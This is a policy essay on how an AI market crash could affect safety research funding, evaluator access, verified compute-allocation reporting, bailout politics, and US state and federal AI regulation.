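Researchers at universities and nonprofits depend on grants, and several of the largest donors made money from technology shares. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both fund safety research and invested early in Anthropic.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If AI shares halve and its other investments lose 15%, it has $6.4 billion left, and 5% of that is $320 million. To keep its grants at $500 million, it would have to give away 7.8% a year, which it could afford through a short crash but not a long one.

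Some donors keep AI shares on purpose, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares rise, and the donor has more to spend when safety work is most urgent. If AI stalls, the donor loses money, but safety work is also less urgent. This works only when share prices follow capability, and in the autumn of 2026 chip shares fell while AI systems improved faster than before. A deeper fall of that kind would reduce funding for safety research without reducing the need for it.

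The Anthropic founders' fortunes could make this dependence much larger. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of the seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The money may go to many causes, and its value depends on one company's share price. A pledge of a million Anthropic shares would have fallen below $83 million in the week after the company went public and risen to about $120 million by December 4. A charity that hired staff based on the higher figure would struggle to pay them if the price fell again.

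Safety researchers suddenly lost a large donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund made grants from the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and its collapse left some recipients without money they had been promised. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion to repay customers.

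Outside evaluators also depend on access to the companies they examine. In METR's October 2026 assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what it had left out.

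Such an arrangement takes staff time on both sides, and a developer cutting jobs could easily describe ending it as a saving. Anthropic could give the same reason for postponing the inside access it has promised outside evaluators. If a crash reduced both grants and company access, evaluators would lose staff and information at the same time.

### Making the shares checkable

Commitments of compute are easier to verify than most promises. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. EconoTimes adds that the company discussed reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the compute that AI research agents may use.

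Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check such limits in four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the account or person responsible. For work with models it also records the model and, where customers' contracts allow, the transcript.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI systems and people then classify each job as capability work or something else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
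3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

The 30 random project descriptions can expose mislabelled work. The company picks projects with probability proportional to the compute they use, so if a fraction *f* of the supposedly harmless compute is really capability research, the chance that at least one description reveals it is 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰. That chance is 96% if 10% of the compute is mislabelled and 45% if 2% is, assuming that a reader can recognise capability research from a short description.

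Classifying the work is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend an equally strict definition, because a company under pressure will relabel capability work as safety work. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape a limit. The drawback is that a company gets no credit for safety work that also makes its models better.

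The proposal includes an invented example of a company's compute before and after a deliberate slowdown:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster, by about a year. They think this alone would probably not prevent an AI takeover. Most of the compute taken from capability research would go to customers. The plan fits a boom better than a crash, because customers would have to want more than twice their previous share. In a slump,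 much of the compute could sit idle unless the company gave it to safety research.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not stop a determined company from cheating during a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it is accurate enough to check a cap of 15 or 20%, but the error is larger than the 4% that safety and other non-capability research receives in their example. A company could then end its safety work and stay within the margin of error. It could also cheat by running capability research on chips outside its logs, and a crash that halved rents would make those chips cheaper.

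Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs verified reports of how companies allocate compute, because a company could break almost any other compute limit if nobody monitored it. Auditors could start from a company's own records, with government support if possible. Checking a rival country is harder. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty made in late 2026 to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down.

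To detect safety cuts in a crash, readers would need the reports to include total chip-hours as well as percentages. From percentages alone, the company whose safety share rose from 6% to 12% while its research compute halved would appear to have doubled its safety effort. Developers may resist publishing totals because a rival could use them to estimate the size of the next model. They could instead give the totals to the auditor, who could publish only whether safety compute had risen or fallen.

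## Public concern and regulation after a crash

Few developers will pay outside auditors to check their safety spending unless a government requires it, and a crash would change what governments are willing to require. Americans were already worried about AI before the autumn sell-off. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. This concern has not followed the stock market. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late 2021 and 38% in December 2022, although the Nasdaq had lost about a third of its value in 2022. The share rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and was still 50% in 2025. However, few people saw the 2022 fall as reflecting on AI's prospects, so a crash led by AI companies might affect opinion differently.

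Some commentators expect politicians to stop listening to warnings about powerful AI after such a crash. Others expect AI companies to lose their influence over regulation, and still others expect governments to protect the companies.

### Warnings that lose their audience

In *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) predicted that after a crash the public would see people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for another bubble, and that new policy would be harder to pass for some years. Todd did not think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might have added a couple of years to Todd's estimate of when AI would transform the economy, but would hardly have changed Todd's view of how much society should invest in safety.

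Leicht's *Bubble Politics* explains how a crash could happen while AI keeps improving. Some AI investments depend on futures that conflict with each other. For example, some data centres will pay off only if a few countries run AI for the whole world, and others only if every country insists on running its own. Once one of these futures looks unlikely, the investors who bet on it sell, and nervous investors elsewhere may follow. Politicians may then decide that AI was overrated, and prices could fall again because investors rely on political support for permits, energy and favourable copyright rules.

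Leicht thinks experts on advanced AI would lose credibility after a crash, because they earned it by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people expected. AI developers may be the most exposed, since they made the most optimistic public predictions. Policymakers would compare the old memos they have kept with share prices. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would also lose credibility, since they often depend on the belief that AI will become extremely capable. Leicht expects populist politicians to take advantage of this to crack down on the industry, so there could be more regulation but less of it aimed at catastrophic risks.

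Leicht advises the experts to stay quiet for a while after a crash, instead of insisting that they never promised rising share prices. But time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in late 2026, and even if that growth slowed a lot, policymakers would be making decisions about new models without hearing from the people who had studied them most closely.

### Companies with less power to resist

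Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research projects and writes as Remmelt, expects a crash to help people who want strict rules. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) predicts that executives short of money will struggle to fight off restrictions while journalists turn against them and the public grows angry about the waste. Remmelt's October 2024 post, *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, proposes using the crash to pass limits on compute, bans on scraping data, worker protections and product liability.

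Remmelt agrees with Todd that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, but thinks strict rules can pass without those warnings, because artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and workers already want to restrict AI companies for their own reasons. In the 2024 forum thread *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, the commenter huw suggested using a lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models and agree international treaties. Remmelt proposed requiring companies to get a model approved for specific uses before selling it, with independent auditors checking the safety tests.

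A coalition of this kind was forming before the sell-off. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) describes a plan by Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, to work with Republicans who care about civil liberties. But the plan concentrates on privacy and surveillance rules, which would do little to stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

Remmelt's argument also depends on the companies losing their political power, but the largest would keep most of it. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, which is about 0.02% of the low end of its planned 2026 capital spending. A company could halve its data-centre budget without cutting its lobbying. Knight Lee, commenting on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, adds that people would keep using AI, that larger companies would buy the developers that failed, and that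 the developers probably wouldn't all fail at once.

Predicting a crash can also damage a campaigner's credibility. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt wins $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026 and loses $5,000 if it doesn't. The bet defines a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic earned many times those amounts in 2025 and 2026, so Remmelt has in effect lost. At those odds, the bet was reasonable for anyone who put the chance of a crash above one in six.

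### Governments that step in

Governments might instead protect AI companies because a collapse would mean losing jobs, savings and military advantage. Quartz reported in late 2025, however, that the White House and the left-wing Democratic Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had both ruled out a bailout. On November 2, 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the industry had plenty of cash and that financially strong companies could buy or fund any that got into trouble, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. Such a private rescue would leave fewer independent developers.

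Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he does not want the government to bail out the company if it fails, but campaigners doubt such denials. In its campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, The People United points out that OpenAI's finance chief publicly urged a federal "backstop" for the company's data-centre debt. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry in advance, whatever the circumstances.

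Governments can help AI companies without bailing them out. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists existing American government support, including investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, sales deals arranged with other countries, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. In November 2026 President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and the former labour secretary Robert Reich saw this as a possible step towards a taxpayer bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026) calls a bill on building permits a bailout, which stretches the term because faster permits would also help companies that need no rescue.

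Pressure for a rescue would depend on who lost money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) distinguishes a technology bust, in which shareholders and technology workers bear most of the losses, from a crash across the whole economy. But private lenders have financed data centres with money from pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts, so failed projects could hurt people who never bought AI shares. Banks might also lend less to other industries. Ramzanali opposes a bailout in either case and argues that the public should get something in return for any relief, such as shares in the companies.

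Public ownership could make a government less willing to regulate. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism to do the same with AI developers. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $850 billion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 5% would reduce the value of the government's stake by $4.25 billion. But owning shares may also give a government more control over the company. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump considered taking stakes and threatened penalties over AI agents that go rogue.

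### Two questions that separate the predictions

The likely political response depends on whether politicians treat falling share prices as proof that the technology has failed, and on whether models keep improving during the crash.

| | Politicians think AI has failed | Politicians think investors overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving | Todd's and Leicht's fear: less attention while the danger grows | Best chance of strict rules on AI itself |
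| Models stop improving | Little urgency, and less new danger | Reform of finance and accounting |

A rescue is possible in any of these cases, but most likely when politicians still think AI is important for jobs and defence.

The autumn of 2026 belongs in the top right of the table, though the fall in share prices was too small to be a real test. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in two months while models improved faster than before. Hassett described the fall as a normal adjustment after strong gains. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes a resolution that Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, unveiled on October 28. The resolution covers companies that become insolvent when revenue falls short, whether or not AI works.

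Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Remmelt's essay, argues that cloud companies would suffer most in a deeper crash, because developers can cut research quickly while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Models would probably keep improving, but more slowly. Earlier estimates suggest that time horizons would still double every 11 to 25 months if research compute stopped growing. Politicians who had decided that AI was a failure would see evidence against that view within a year or two, if people who could explain the evidence were still talking to them.

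### What Congress did after 2000 and 2008

After the dot-com crash, American politicians turned their attention from regulating the internet to regulating company accounts. In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq's peak, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In October 2001 a new chairman dropped the request and said the agency would enforce existing law instead. Todd's argument would predict this, although a change of president and the attacks of September 11 had also changed the government's priorities. Ramzanali adds that the dot-com bubble helped advertising based on personal data develop.

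The accounting scandals had the opposite effect. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the House passed a fairly mild bill the following April. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which had passed the House 423–3 and the Senate 99–0. It created a regulator for auditors, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and restricted the consulting services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. So Remmelt is right that companies can suddenly lose the power to block strict rules. But Congress regulated the fraud the crash had exposed, and the government let WorldCom go bankrupt.

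After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion for the financial system in less than three weeks, but took 22 months to pass the Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks. Ramzanali calls Dodd–Frank a hurried law that left the largest banks bigger than before, though other researchers found that it made the financial system safer. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) take the Great Recession as a warning to Democrats that voters punish politicians who seem to help the rich.

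A government rescue does not always lead to weaker rules. In May 2009, carmakers publicly supported much stricter fuel-economy standards. They had little choice, because the president wanted the standards and General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans. A president who wanted to win an AI race with China could use the same bargaining power over rescued AI companies to demand faster development.

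New rules would also arrive slowly. Sarbanes–Oxley came 28 months after the Nasdaq's peak. If a crash began with the index's record high in October 2026, a new law would come in February 2029 after the same delay, when the next president has already taken office. By then time horizons would have grown about 220-fold at the 2026 pace, or two- to sixfold at the slower pace estimated for a crash. Ramzanali therefore wants Congress to prepare its reforms before a crisis.

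The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* summarises those reforms, which include limits on circular financing, a new regulator for digital markets, and a public cloud service built from bankrupt companies' data centres. Ramzanali would also force companies to choose between developing AI models and owning data centres, as the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from investment banks. These reforms could have mixed effects on safety. A public cloud could give researchers cheap compute for safety experiments, but could also keep capabilities advancing. Separating models from data centres could take away Google DeepMind's protection against a funding cut, since Alphabet would have to give up either its data centres or its models.

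### State laws that apply in any market

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and none of them depends on how the market is doing.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500m in yearly revenue |
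| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Large developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Large frontier developers |

The Paypers, a payments news site, reported the New York details in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits as the first that any state had required.

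A shrinking company is unlikely to avoid California's extra duties for large developers by falling below the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion would have to fall by 99%. For a developer with revenue of $800 million, a fall of 38% would be enough, but California counts the previous calendar year's revenue, so the developer would keep its extra duties until the following January. California also adds the revenue of affiliated companies, so the law would treat a struggling developer of frontier models as large if Amazon or Microsoft bought it.

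Companies are more likely to avoid the law through its compute threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Anthropic's chief architect. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but better algorithms still let developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold. A crash would encourage smaller training runs, so the law could cover fewer new models even as new models became more dangerous. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only legislators can change them.

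The laws also don't set a minimum for safety spending. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it when money is short, though California requires the company to publish any material change and the reasons within 30 days. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, delaying its release by two weeks to finish the required work would cost about $500 million in sales, so a company close to bankruptcy might prefer to risk the fine.

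Enforcement could also weaken. California relies heavily on income tax from investment gains, and in 2003, after the dot-com crash, it faced a budget gap of about $38 billion. A gap like that leaves a state with less money for regulators and more reason to avoid upsetting large employers.

Legislators can also raise a threshold. Dodd–Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the figure to $250 billion in 2018, after banks lobbied for a change. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold. AI companies asking for relief during a slump could make a similar case for raising the $500 million threshold.

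### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Casar wants an early vote on the resolution against bailouts. The resolution is not binding and would leave existing financial assistance and bankruptcy law unchanged. Luckey reports that it also calls for help for households and workers, legal action against executives whose unlawful conduct contributed to a failure, and more disclosure of AI companies' debts. That disclosure would let outsiders see earlier which developers were running out of money.

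Some of the same politicians take powerful AI seriously, which weakens Leicht's claim that the left tends to reject the premise. A letter in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes advanced models as a clear risk to Americans' safety and security. Casar and Sanders introduced a bill around the start of September to ban AI models that could surpass human cognition, Common Dreams reported. A crash that made voters angrier at AI companies might strengthen these politicians even if it hurt the reputations of experts who had worked closely with the companies.

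President Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. His administration also opposes many state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Congress has been less hostile, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Sarbanes–Oxley had enough votes to override a veto, but only after WorldCom's fraud had turned both parties against the same kind of company.
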